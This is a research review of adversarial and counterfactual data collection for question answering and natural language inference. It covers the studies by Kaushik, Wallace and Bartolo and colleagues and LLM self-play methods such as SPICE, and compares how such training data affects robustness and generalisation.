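*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) had already used a similar method on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. Crowdworkers changed up to four words in a question so that its answer flipped, and kept going until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer, even if it still answered correctly. Other people then checked every question, first alongside its variants and then alone. This expanded about 4,000 original questions to 17,000.

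Whether the edited questions are better for training depends on how much they cost. If an edit costs 60% as much as a new question, the budget for 1,500 new questions buys about 2,140 questions in groups of one original and three edits. If an edit costs as much as a new question, the same budget buys 1,500. At the 60% cost, RoBERTa trained on the groups was 9% more robust to small expert edits and 4.5% better on yes-or-no questions from another dataset, MultiRC. The MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so that gain is about a dozen answers. When the number of questions was equal, using more edits and fewer originals made no difference on two of the three tests.

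The advantage therefore comes mostly from getting more questions for the money. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one might cost $0.60. But Kaushik and colleagues paid only $0.15 for a freely written question. Although the tasks differ, editing would save nothing at that price.

Most other evidence comes from counterfactually augmented data, in which people make the smallest edit that changes an example's correct label, usually with no model to fool. Kaushik and colleagues cite earlier work, including their own, in which such data improved accuracy on new sources. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found no such advantage in natural language inference. RoBERTa trained on 1,700 original examples and their edited versions, 8,300 examples in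 total, did about as well on a dataset with more varied sources as RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. Adding the edited versions did improve on training with the 1,700 originals alone, but adding any new examples would also have helped.

RoBERTa did worse on one test after training on the edited set than after training on the originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the correct label unchanged but exposes models that treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an association already present in the originals. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

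Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for such results. People edit useful features, but a model trained on the edits may fail to learn other useful features that the editors left unchanged. Edits can also make existing artefacts worse. For example, if editors usually reverse a statement by inserting "not", the word becomes an even better predictor of the label. Joshi and He conclude that the edits are not diverse enough.

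Looser edits may help. In sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that machine-written edits, which did not have to be minimal, led to better accuracy on most tests from other sources than crowdworkers' minimal edits did. This suggests a trade-off for question answering, since larger edits add more variety than small ones but could again change the mix of questions, which small edits preserve. None of these studies had people edit extractive questions until a model failed, so they don't show whether Kaushik and colleagues' proposal would prevent the losses on ordinary questions.

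## Do more rounds against an updated model change the result?

In dynamic adversarial data collection (DADC), researchers retrain the model after each round and ask people to fool the new version. Wallace and colleagues ran the longest such experiment. On a test whose writers were not trying to fool a model, models trained on 20 rounds of this data made 26% fewer errors than models trained on standard data. But the test covered the same ten passages as the training data, and the two groups of models did about equally well on other passages. The experiment also used a task other than question answering, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on question answering.

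### Why repetition might help

In a single round, as in the randomised study by Kaushik and colleagues, writers can keep exploiting the same weakness in the model. Retraining the model after each round should push them towards new weaknesses, so Wallace and colleagues expected more rounds to cover more of the task.

Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task in the main AFLite experiment. In NLI, a text (the premise) may entail a statement (the hypothesis), contradict it, or do neither. For example, a premise that contrasts melee weapons, used hand to hand, with ranged weapons contradicts the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The premise corresponds to the passage in question answering, and people write the hypothesis as they would a question.

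For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues collected three rounds of such examples and labelled 500 from each by hand. Numerical reasoning, such as working out an age from two dates, appeared in 38% of the first sample and 32% of the second. In the third it appeared in 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures), while inferences about word meaning became more common. As *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) points out, a model retrained on the first round should get better at numerical examples, which would push writers towards other types. But the third round also added news, fiction and other sources to the Wikipedia passages, which may explain some of the change.

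### How far repetition can go in theory

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, worry that models might forget what they learned in earlier rounds. They argue that if researchers keep using those rounds, writers will eventually expose, and so correct, every bias. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, are less hopeful, even though they assume that writers find all of a model's errors and that a perfect model is possible.

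Suppose that a model is always wrong on at most 5% of the mixture of examples it was trained on. Model A is trained on ordinary examples and is wrong on 5% of them. Model B is trained on half ordinary examples and half A's errors. Even if all of B's mistakes fall among A's errors, B gets at most 10% of those errors wrong, so A and B are both wrong on at most 0.5% of ordinary examples. Model C is trained on equal parts of ordinary examples, A's errors and B's errors, so it can share few mistakes with either model. A majority vote of the three is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. In general, three rounds reduce an error rate of ε to on the order of ε².

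The guarantee doesn't improve after that, because each earlier batch becomes a smaller part of the mixture. With 19 batches of errors, the mixture has 20 equal parts, each 5% of the total, so a model with a 5% error rate could fail completely on an earlier batch and repeat the mistakes it had corrected. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds there are tasks on which the error of the vote stays at or above ε²/8. This is a worst case, but the error also stopped falling before it reached zero in their simulations with existing NLI examples. These simulations gave more weight to examples that the latest model got wrong, instead of having people write new ones.

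The result also depends on the initial training data. If these data differ from the examples of interest, the bound includes another term, proportional to ε times the distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, the guarantee is no better after three rounds than after one.

More rounds could also worsen the label noise that a single round already produces, unless other people check the examples. No model can learn to predict random labels, so every new model fails on the mislabelled examples again, and they accumulate. If their share of the original data exceeds the model's usual error rate, they can become a substantial part of the training mixture.

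### Experiments with a few rounds

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked people to write offensive messages that a BERT-based classifier would mark as safe. They collected three rounds of 1,000 messages and retrained the classifier after each. It became much harder to fool, and writers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. The researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who saw no model.

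After three rounds, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6 F1 on adversarial messages, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the standard messages. F1 here combines precision and recall in detecting offensive messages. The adversarially trained classifier scored lower than the other on messages written without a model (83.7 compared with 88.0) and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages (78.0 compared with 82.1). Its score on the Wikipedia comments had been 81.3 after one round and fell with each further round. The gain on adversarial data and the loss on ordinary data resemble the single-round results in question answering, and further rounds made the loss slightly larger.

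*Adversarial NLI* is a much larger dataset, with about 163,000 training examples, including attempts that failed to fool the model. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with these examples without changing its total size. Accuracy on the first round's validation examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, and on the third round's from 31.1% to 40.5%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points on SNLI and MultiNLI, the standard datasets that supplied the rest of the training data.

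Earlier rounds did little to prepare a model for later ones. The people writing the examples tried to fool BERT only in the first round. On third-round test examples, where guessing would score 33%, BERT scored 28.8% after training on ordinary data alone, 33.4% with the first two rounds added, and 46.1% with all three. The writers had evidently found new weaknesses, as intended, but correcting the old ones had not made BERT generally harder to fool.

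Some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning. RoBERTa scored 22.1% on the third-round test without any adversarial training data and 44.4% after training on all the data. It still scored 42.8% when the premises were removed from both training and testing, so regularities in how people phrased the hypotheses could account for most of the gain. Nie and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two scores that the test is extremely hard.

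Combining rounds can still be useful. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) found that, in a four-round project on German hate speech, 800 examples drawn from all four rounds improved the classifier far more than 800 from any single round. However, people wrote new examples in only two of the rounds, so the benefit may have come more from the variety of collection methods than from updating the model.

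### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues asked what would happen if collection continued for years. To make this feasible, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, on subjects such as the physics of sound and Michael Faraday's childhood. Writers produced hypotheses that either definitely followed from a paragraph or did not. Using only these two labels was meant to reduce disagreement about which one applied.

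The experiment had three arms, each with its own writers and 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses. In the first arm, writers saw no model. In the second, they wrote against a fixed model, a RoBERTa already trained on large NLI datasets. In the third, they started with the same RoBERTa, but Wallace and colleagues updated it after every round using all the data collected in that arm so far. Writers with a model earned a bonus for every hypothesis that fooled it and passed the checks.

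At least three other people labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. Wallace and colleagues kept a hypothesis if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did. They did not require it to have fooled the model, so in this respect their training sets resemble the random draw in the study by Kaushik and colleagues more than its fooling-only set.

For the main test, three of the authors wrote 680 examples about the same ten paragraphs and five other NLI researchers wrote 320, all without a model in the loop. Fifteen crowdworkers then labelled each example, and Wallace and colleagues removed the 21 on which nine or fewer chose the intended label. On the remaining examples, 93.2% of individual answers were correct.

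Standard data gave the highest accuracy after each of the first four rounds, but after 20 rounds the best model from the updated-model arm reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for standard data. The quantity of data does not explain the result, because the standard training set was the largest of the three, with 7,684 verified examples compared with 6,911 in the updated-model arm.

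The fixed-model arm's results fell between those of the other two arms and differed significantly from both at the 5% level. So having people try to fool a model produced better training data than standard collection even when the model stayed the same, and updating the model accounts for only part of the total gain.

The data might suit only the kind of model that writers faced. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a different pre-trained model, on the data from each arm. It scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with data from the fixed-model arm and 85.8% with data from the updated-model arm. The ranking is the same as for RoBERTa, but the updated-model data reduces ALBERT's errors by only 16% relative to standard data. The 1.2-point gap between the fixed and updated arms is about a dozen test examples. Updating the model therefore seems to have helped RoBERTa partly by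 targeting RoBERTa's own weaknesses.

The test set might also favour adversarial data, because its writers were NLI researchers trying to write challenging examples, and they may have produced the kind of complicated hypotheses that fool models. Wallace and colleagues found the same trends on validation examples pooled from all three arms, but two of those arms were adversarial, so this check doesn't remove the concern.

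### How the examples differed

The next table compares the hypotheses from the three arms. The share of entailed examples comes from the full datasets, and the measures below it come from samples of equal size.

| Measure | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed examples (%) | 41.5 | 43.7 | 45.4 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailed examples among those with high overlap (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |
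| Average length (words) | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |

Higher accuracy from a model that sees only the hypothesis indicates stronger artefacts. This accuracy drops from 75.4% with standard data to 69.7% with data from the updated-model arm. The fixed-model arm shows the same drop, so updating the model did not reduce the artefacts further.

Some of the drop may also come from a more even balance of labels. Always guessing "not entailed" would be right 58.5% of the time on the standard data and 54.6% on the updated-model data. The hypothesis-only model beats this guess by 16.9 and 15.1 points respectively, so the difference between the datasets is much smaller by this measure than in raw accuracy.

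The improvement is clearer for the overlap artefact. Among standard examples in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, 54.2% are entailed, compared with 41.5% of all standard examples, so high overlap helps predict the label. In the updated-model arm, the corresponding figures are 47.3% and 45.4%, so high overlap barely helps.

The updated-model arm also has the most varied vocabulary and the most complex sentences. Sentence complexity rose over the rounds in this arm but stayed roughly constant in the other two, as one would expect if writers had to work harder against each new model. Some of the extra variety may be due to length, since this arm's hypotheses are about 20% longer than the standard ones and longer hypotheses contain more distinct word sequences.

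### No advantage on other premises

After the final round, Wallace and colleagues tested the models on HANS, which targets the overlap shortcut, and on the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, which uses kinds of text absent from MultiNLI's training set. Models from all three arms had accuracy comparable to one another and to the RoBERTa model they started from. This result matters as much as the gain on the main test, because only these two tests use premises that the models had not seen in the new data.

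A small effect would not be surprising, because each arm added only about 7,000 examples on ten paragraphs to a model already trained on the 943,000 examples in SNLI and MultiNLI. The new data could teach the model much more about Faraday's family without changing how it processes other texts. Wallace and colleagues hope that running DADC on many more passages would produce a similar gain for NLI in general, but their experiment doesn't test this.

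The result on HANS is harder to dismiss. The link between high overlap and entailment had almost disappeared in the updated-model data, yet training on that data did not make the model noticeably better on HANS, which tests cases where this shortcut fails. The large datasets used earlier may have established the shortcut too firmly for 7,000 further examples to weaken it.

These tests also showed no loss, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found losses on the MRQA sets. Repeated updating can't explain the difference, because the fixed-model arm avoided a loss too. More likely reasons are the large amount of ordinary data the model had already learned from, the inclusion of unsuccessful attempts, and the checking of every example.

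### The cost of each example

Wallace and colleagues estimate that an example from the updated-model arm cost about twice as much as a standard one, because people took longer to write and verify it. The checks also rejected more hypotheses, 37% compared with 30%. Kiela and colleagues report a similar difference for larger projects. An example cost about $1.00 in *Adversarial NLI*, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in the separately validated parts of SNLI and MultiNLI. They expect costs to rise over the rounds as models become harder to fool.

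Wallace and colleagues still consider DADC the better value, because accuracy with standard data soon levelled off. But this depends on the size of the project. With equal numbers of examples, standard data was ahead after four rounds. If DADC costs twice as much, four rounds of it cost as much as eight rounds of standard collection, which produce 4,400 hypotheses, or 440 per paragraph. Standard data should still be ahead at that point unless the extra examples reduce accuracy. Few projects collect so many examples about each passage, though one covering many passages might reach the same point with fewer per passage.

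### What this means for question answering

Wallace and colleagues called for similar experiments in question answering, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest attempt was Dynabench's second round of question-answering data, in which writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and the first round's data, AdversarialQA. Kiela and colleagues report 36,406 examples across the two rounds, but they don't compare models trained with and without the second.

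Other projects did related work but did not test its effect on training. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), an earlier study of trivia questions ran two rounds and retrained the systems on a larger dataset in between. Nie and colleagues describe the outcome as a small set of challenge questions. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) took part in a workshop on DADC, writing extractive questions. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, they analysed how often different groups of annotators fooled the model and what this cost.

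*Models in the Loop* offers a partial substitute, because its questions were written against an ELECTRA model already trained on AdversarialQA and so resemble a later round. But no group wrote questions under the same conditions against an ELECTRA without that training, so the study can't show whether updating the model helped. Both this study and the one by Wallace and colleagues kept unsuccessful attempts to fool the model and had people check every training example. These choices, rather than the additional rounds, could explain why both studies look more favourable than the one by Kaushik and colleagues.

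The NLI result is most relevant to a system that answers questions about a fixed collection of documents, such as a company's manuals. If the developer can collect hundreds of questions per passage, there is some reason to expect DADC to work better than standard collection. The NLI experiment gives no reason to expect an advantage on questions about unfamiliar documents, which the MRQA sets test.

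Repeated rounds may also be harder to do well in extractive question answering. Wallace and colleagues reduced disagreement by using only two labels, whereas extractive questions often have several acceptable answers. If disputed questions like those in AdversarialQA stay in the training data, a retrained model will still be marked wrong on such questions, and each round will collect more of them.

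## Can machine-generated questions extend the benefit of adversarial data?

Machine-generated questions can make a model harder to fool, and they may help with questions from other sources. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) trained a question generator partly on the 30,000 human training questions in AdversarialQA and used it to write many more. Adding these to the human data raised RoBERTa's average score on AdversarialQA by up to 3.7 F1 points and halved how often people could fool it. Scores also rose on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. But no model in the study was trained on as many machine-written questions in an ordinary style, so the MRQA gains may come from having more data.

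### From passage to training question

The pipeline has four stages. The first chooses passages, mostly from SQuAD's training set. One is about the Master, a character in the television series *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, Derek Jacobi re-introduced the character in the 2007 episode "Utopia", John Simm then took over the role, and Michelle Gomez played a later, female version.

In the second stage, a model picks out likely answers. It gives each run of words, from word i to word j, a probability of being an answer:

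p(i, j) = σ(s_i · e_j / √d)

Here s_i and e_j are lists of d numbers that represent word i as a possible start and word j as a possible end, and σ is again the logistic function. Because the model scores each run of words separately, it can propose overlapping answers, such as "Santa Clara" and "Santa Clara, California", as human answers do in over 90% of passages. The model found 44% of the human answers on test passages, compared with 30% for software that picks out names, dates and numbers. One answer in the *Doctor Who* passage is "Derek Jacobi".

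In the third stage, BART, a pre-trained text-generation model, writes a question for that answer. The question's style depends on which human-written questions BART was trained on.

| BART's training questions | Question generated for "Derek Jacobi" |
|---|---|
| SQuAD | Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode "Utopia"? |
| BiDAF-beating | Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor? |
| RoBERTa-beating | Who was the first actor to play the Master? |
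| All of AdversarialQA | Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm? |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | Who re-introduced the character of the Master? |

The second question doesn't fit the answer, because Simm played the Master, not the Doctor. The third is doubtful because the passage describes a re-introduction. Bartolo and colleagues checked 30 questions from each version of BART by hand. They judged 28 valid when BART was trained on both SQuAD and AdversarialQA, but only 21 when it was trained on just the questions that beat BiDAF or just those that beat RoBERTa.

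The fourth stage tries to correct such errors. Six question-answering models, trained with different random seeds, answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the software keeps it. Otherwise, if at least two give the same answer, that answer replaces the intended one, and if no two answers match, the software discards the question. A shared answer can still be wrong. If two models answered "Michelle Gomez" to the question about the Tenth Doctor, the question would stay in the data with that answer, despite its false premise.

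This stage favours questions on which models agree, so it works against adversarial selection. The generated questions therefore imitate the style of adversarial questions but are not selected for fooling a model.

### Training on synthetic questions alone

Even without synthetic questions, adding the human adversarial data to SQuAD about doubles RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa-beating questions, from 26.7 to 54.2 F1, as it did in *Beat the AI*. The next table compares this result with training only on synthetic questions. Except in the last row, each synthetic set has about 87,600 questions, the same number as SQuAD, and uses answers that people chose.

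| Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF-beating | BERT-beating | RoBERTa-beating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Human, SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 86.9 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Synthetic, SQuAD style | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
| Synthetic, BiDAF-beating style | 80.4 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 32.5 |
| Synthetic, AdversarialQA style | 80.1 | 53.0 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| Synthetic, both styles | 84.7 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
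| Synthetic, both styles, relabelled (380,785) | 87.0 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |

Without relabelling, models trained on the best synthetic set score 21 points lower on the questions that beat RoBERTa than models trained on the human data. Relabelling and a much larger set reduce the gap to 8 points. Quantity matters a good deal, since training on a sample of 15,000 relabelled questions gave a score of only 34.9. The synthetic data also depends on the human questions, because BART learned from them and the six relabelling models presumably did too.

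The comparison between the SQuAD and BiDAF-beating styles is the most direct, because BART learned from 10,000 human questions in each case. The BiDAF-beating style raises the score on the RoBERTa-beating questions by 10.2 points and lowers the score on SQuAD by 2.2. So the style of the questions affects scores on adversarial tests, even when the number of human questions is the same.

### Results of the full system

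For the full system, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa first on synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. One version used about 315,000 synthetic questions on SQuAD passages, and a larger version added 1.5 million on other Wikipedia passages. The table gives F1, averaged over six training runs, with the three AdversarialQA test sets combined.

| Training questions | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | SearchQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
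|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 44.6 | 57.5 | 69.0 | 20.8 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 63.9 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 25.5 | 72.0 | 68.7 |
| The same and 315,000 synthetic | 67.4 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 29.5 | 75.3 | 68.7 |
| The same and 1.8 million synthetic | 67.6 | 63.1 | 65.5 | 34.3 | 75.5 | 68.8 |

The first two rows show that adding AdversarialQA to SQuAD raises the average score on these five unfamiliar sources by 4.1 points, and the score on Natural Questions by 10.2. *Beat the AI* lacked such a result. But the gain may come from the 30,000 extra questions rather than from how they were collected, since Kaushik and colleagues found that standard questions did at least as well as adversarial ones when added to existing data.

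The synthetic questions add another 1.7 points on average, or 2.4 in the larger version. Scores rise by up to 8.8 points on SearchQA and hardly change on Natural Questions, while the larger version loses 5.3 points on TriviaQA.

RoBERTa also improves on SQuAD, from 90.2 to 94.3. However, RoBERTa reached 93.6 in *Beat the AI* after training on SQuAD alone, so the gain might have been smaller with a better-trained baseline. In a single training run with ELECTRA, the synthetic questions added between 0.4 and 3.0 points on the three AdversarialQA tests.

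### Adversarial content or more data?

To settle what caused the MRQA gains, one would need to generate the same number of questions in SQuAD's style, relabel them in the same way, and test the resulting model on the MRQA sets. Bartolo and colleagues didn't do this. Their comparison of styles at equal dataset size comes close, but SQuAD is the only MRQA set it covers, and the adversarial style did slightly worse there.

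The larger version of the full system has nearly six times as many synthetic questions as the smaller one, in the same style but on more varied passages. This adds only 0.2 points on AdversarialQA, but 3.1 on NewsQA and 4.8 on SearchQA, at least as much as the first 315,000 questions added. More questions and more varied passages can therefore produce gains of this size on the MRQA sets without any change in style, so they probably caused much of the improvement there, though adversarial content may also contribute.

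### Tests of comprehension skills

Bartolo and colleagues also used CheckList, a collection of simple tests that each target one skill. In one example, a passage describes Lauren as a Japanese adviser, and a question asks for her job. The right answer is "adviser", and "a Japanese adviser" counts as a failure. The table gives RoBERTa's failure rates in percent.

| Test | SQuAD | With AdversarialQA | With 315,000 synthetic | With 1.8 million synthetic |
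|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the question | 85.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Profession or nationality | 68.8 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 5.9 |
| "Former" and "latter" | 93.9 | 94.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| "He" and "she" | 2.9 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the passage | 14.9 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| Typing error in the question | 12.5 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Average of all tests | 34.3 | 22.4 | 20.7 | 19.3 |

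Most of the average improvement came from the human adversarial data. But that data made almost no difference when the test added an irrelevant sentence or a typing error, the kind of change that defines brittleness. Synthetic questions reduced both failure rates by nearly half or more, though synthetic questions in an ordinary style might have done the same. Some skills got worse, and many results varied widely between training runs.

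*Models in the Loop* reports that training on the 315,000 synthetic questions raised RoBERTa's F1 from 83.4 to 86.0 on AddSent, which also adds a distracting sentence. RoBERTa's score on unaltered SQuAD passages rose almost as much, from 92.5 to 94.8, so most of the AddSent gain seems to come from better general accuracy. ELECTRA's AddSent score fell slightly, from 86.1 to 85.7.

### A trial with human attackers

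Fixed test sets contain questions that fooled older models. To see how easily people could find new failures, Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned each of 135 crowdworkers to one of four versions of RoBERTa. Each person wrote between 5 and 50 questions and earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each one that fooled the model and passed an expert's check.

The validated model error rate is the share of questions that fool the model and pass this check. To stop prolific writers from dominating the result, Bartolo and colleagues calculated the rate for each person and then averaged over the n people:

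average rate = (1/n) × Σ (validated errors for person i / questions from person i)

If one person fools the model with 2 of 5 questions and another with 2 of 50, the average of their rates is 22%, but pooling their questions gives 7%.

| Training questions | People | Average rate (%) | Pooled rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 33 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 40 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| The same and 315,000 synthetic | 32 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
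| The same and 1.8 million synthetic | 30 | 12.3 | 9.2 |

The difference between the two synthetic versions could easily be chance, with so few people per model. The halving from 17.6% to 8.8% is more convincing, because the drop in the pooled rates is even larger.

The human adversarial data doubled RoBERTa's F1 on the questions that had beaten it but lowered the average error rate by a surprisingly small 3.1 percentage points. People could apparently still find weaknesses in the new model that the 30,000 questions had not corrected. All the passages came from Wikipedia, as SQuAD's do, so the trial measures resistance to new attacks and not accuracy on other kinds of text.

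### Suggestions for human writers

A generator can also help people write questions. *Models in the Loop* calls such software a generative annotation assistant. The writer highlights an answer, the assistant suggests a question, and the writer can accept, edit or ignore it. In some groups the assistant also suggested the answer.

Three of the study's twenty groups had an assistant but no model to fool, and fifteen had both. The assistants differed in their training data (SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both) and in which suggestions they offered first. Some started with the suggestions the generator rated most likely, some with those a question-answering model answered worst, and some with those it answered with the least certainty.

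The table shows the two unassisted groups and four of the others. The fooling rate counts only validated questions, and the last three columns give F1 for an ELECTRA model trained on each group's questions.

| Group | Seconds per question | Fooling rate (%) | SQuAD | RoBERTa-beating | MRQA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unassisted | 57.2 | 0.63 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Standard, likeliest suggestions | 37.5 | 0.62 | 85.5 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
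| Standard, hardest suggestions | 55.6 | 4.02 | 84.7 | 20.0 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial, unassisted | 61.5 | 1.86 | 85.0 | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, likeliest suggestions and answers | 38.5 | 5.63 | 83.8 | 30.7 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial, hardest suggestions and answers | 56.3 | 9.53 | 83.5 | 29.3 | 55.5 |

The assistants made writing up to 34% faster in standard collection and up to 37% faster in adversarial collection, and they raised the adversarial fooling rate up to fivefold. The largest gains in speed and fooling rate came from different groups, but one group came close to both, with 44.2 seconds per question and a fooling rate of 9.46%. That group needed about 11 minutes for each validated question that fooled the model, compared with 81 minutes without an assistant.

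The effect on training is less favourable. For standard collection, the assistants raised the MRQA average by one or two points and changed the score on RoBERTa-beating questions by about one point in either direction. For adversarial collection, they raised the score on RoBERTa-beating questions by up to 3.8 points, but all fifteen assisted groups had a lower MRQA average than the unassisted group. Thirteen of the fifteen still had a lower average after Bartolo and colleagues added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set.

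The gains on AdversarialQA also depended on using assistants trained on AdversarialQA. When the assistant was trained only on SQuAD, scores on the questions that had beaten BERT and those that had beaten RoBERTa were lower than the unassisted group's. The assistants probably passed on the style of the test questions.

Trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Writers who saw hard suggestions but had no model to fool produced more than twice as many model-fooling questions as the unassisted adversarial writers. Yet models trained on the first group's questions averaged 4.5 points lower on MRQA. This fits the earlier suggestion that the attempt itself makes people write more useful questions, although chance may explain part of the gap.

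### Language models as adversarial writers

In more recent work, people don't write any of the questions. Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs*, gave a strong language model and a weaker one the same contract and question. The strong model compared the two answers and rewrote the question to make the answers differ more. After several rounds, the researchers trained the weaker model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, on the final questions and the strong model's answers.

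On 491 questions about three contracts from LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, the weaker model averaged 82.7% accuracy after training on the adversarial questions. It averaged 69.5% without extra training, and 75.8% after training on challenging questions that the strong model had written without reference to the weaker one. The comparison between the two question sets is close to the control missing from the 2021 study, and the adversarial set was the smaller of the two. However, only the adversarial questions were repeatedly rewritten, which might have improved them even without the weaker model's answers. The test also used the same three contracts as the training, so it measures transfer to new questions but not to new documents.

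*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more broadly. It trains one model in two roles. The challenger reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and the reasoner tries to answer the question without the document. Reinforcement learning rewards the reasoner for correct answers and the challenger for questions of suitable difficulty. The challenger's reward peaks when the reasoner's probability p of being right is one half, which is also where the variance of the reasoner's results, p(1 − p), is highest.

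After this training, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 44.9% on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 35.8%. It averaged 43.0% when trained instead on questions from a larger model that did not adapt to the reasoner. Across four base models, the adaptive questions led to scores 1.9 to 4.2 points higher than the non-adaptive ones. The gains transferred well beyond the training questions, but none of the tests involved extractive question answering.

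The choice of reward matters for adversarial collection more generally. When Liu and colleagues gave the challenger a reward of 1 − p, which was highest when the reasoner always failed, the average fell from 44.9% to 40.7%, the lowest of the four rewards they tried. This resembles the poor results from training only on questions that fooled a model, but reinforcement learning adds another cause, because a model trained this way learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly.

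Faulty questions may be another cause. A challenger with this reward is rewarded as much for a wrong reference answer as for a hard question, and the automatic check in *SPICE* covers only the format. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward for a model that writes questions for a search agent, but with a stricter check. The solver must first answer each question correctly when given the documents that the question writer found, mixed with some irrelevant ones, before it tries again with its own searches. Lu and colleagues report gains on a range of search benchmarks, so rewarding failure may work if a check first removes unanswerable questions.

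## Do models trained this way rely less on shortcuts?

They may, but the evidence is thin. In the most direct test so far, a RoBERTa model trained on AdversarialQA relied less on several known shortcuts than one trained on SQuAD. But the difference came from lower accuracy, mainly on questions where the shortcuts work, and its accuracy on the others was no higher. The two training sets also differed in size and in who wrote them. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test on data from writers assigned at random to work with or without a model.

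### Measuring reliance

We can measure how much a model relies on a shortcut by comparing its accuracy on questions where the shortcut works with its accuracy on questions where the shortcut fails. Suppose the overlap shortcut works on 800 of 1,000 test questions.

| Model | Correct where it works | Correct where it fails | Overall accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80% | 50 points |
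| B | 656 of 800 (82%) | 144 of 200 (72%) | 80% | 10 points |

The models have the same overall accuracy, but A relies on the shortcut much more. If their accuracy on each kind of question stays the same, A will score 65% and B 77% on a new dataset where the shortcut works half the time. On a dataset where it works 95% of the time, A will score 87.5% and B 81.5%, so A will look more robust despite relying more on the shortcut.

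A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. A model that answered 40% of each part correctly would have no gap, but would do no better than model A where the shortcut fails. A large gap also doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. In *Look to the Right* (2022), BERT scored 87.9 on SQuAD questions that share words with the passage and 67.1 on those that share none, but people would probably find the second group harder too. A useful measure therefore needs accuracy on both parts and a comparison with people.

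### Seven features of SQuAD questions

Mikula and colleagues developed a measure of this kind and applied it to seven features of SQuAD's validation questions. For each feature, they looked for the threshold that split the questions into the two parts with the largest gap. They then drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each part and recorded the model's EM on every sample. Their estimate, which they call prediction bias, is

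prediction bias = max(0, L₁ − U₂, L₂ − U₁)

where L and U are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores on each part. This is the distance between the low end of the better part's scores and the high end of the worse part's, or zero if the two ranges overlap. At accuracies of 80% to 90%, each range extends two or three points either side of its centre, so the estimate is about five points smaller than the raw gap. An estimate of zero therefore means only that there is no clear gap.

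| Feature | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the answer | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Distance from the answer to the nearest question word | 8.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Similarity of keywords in question and answer | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
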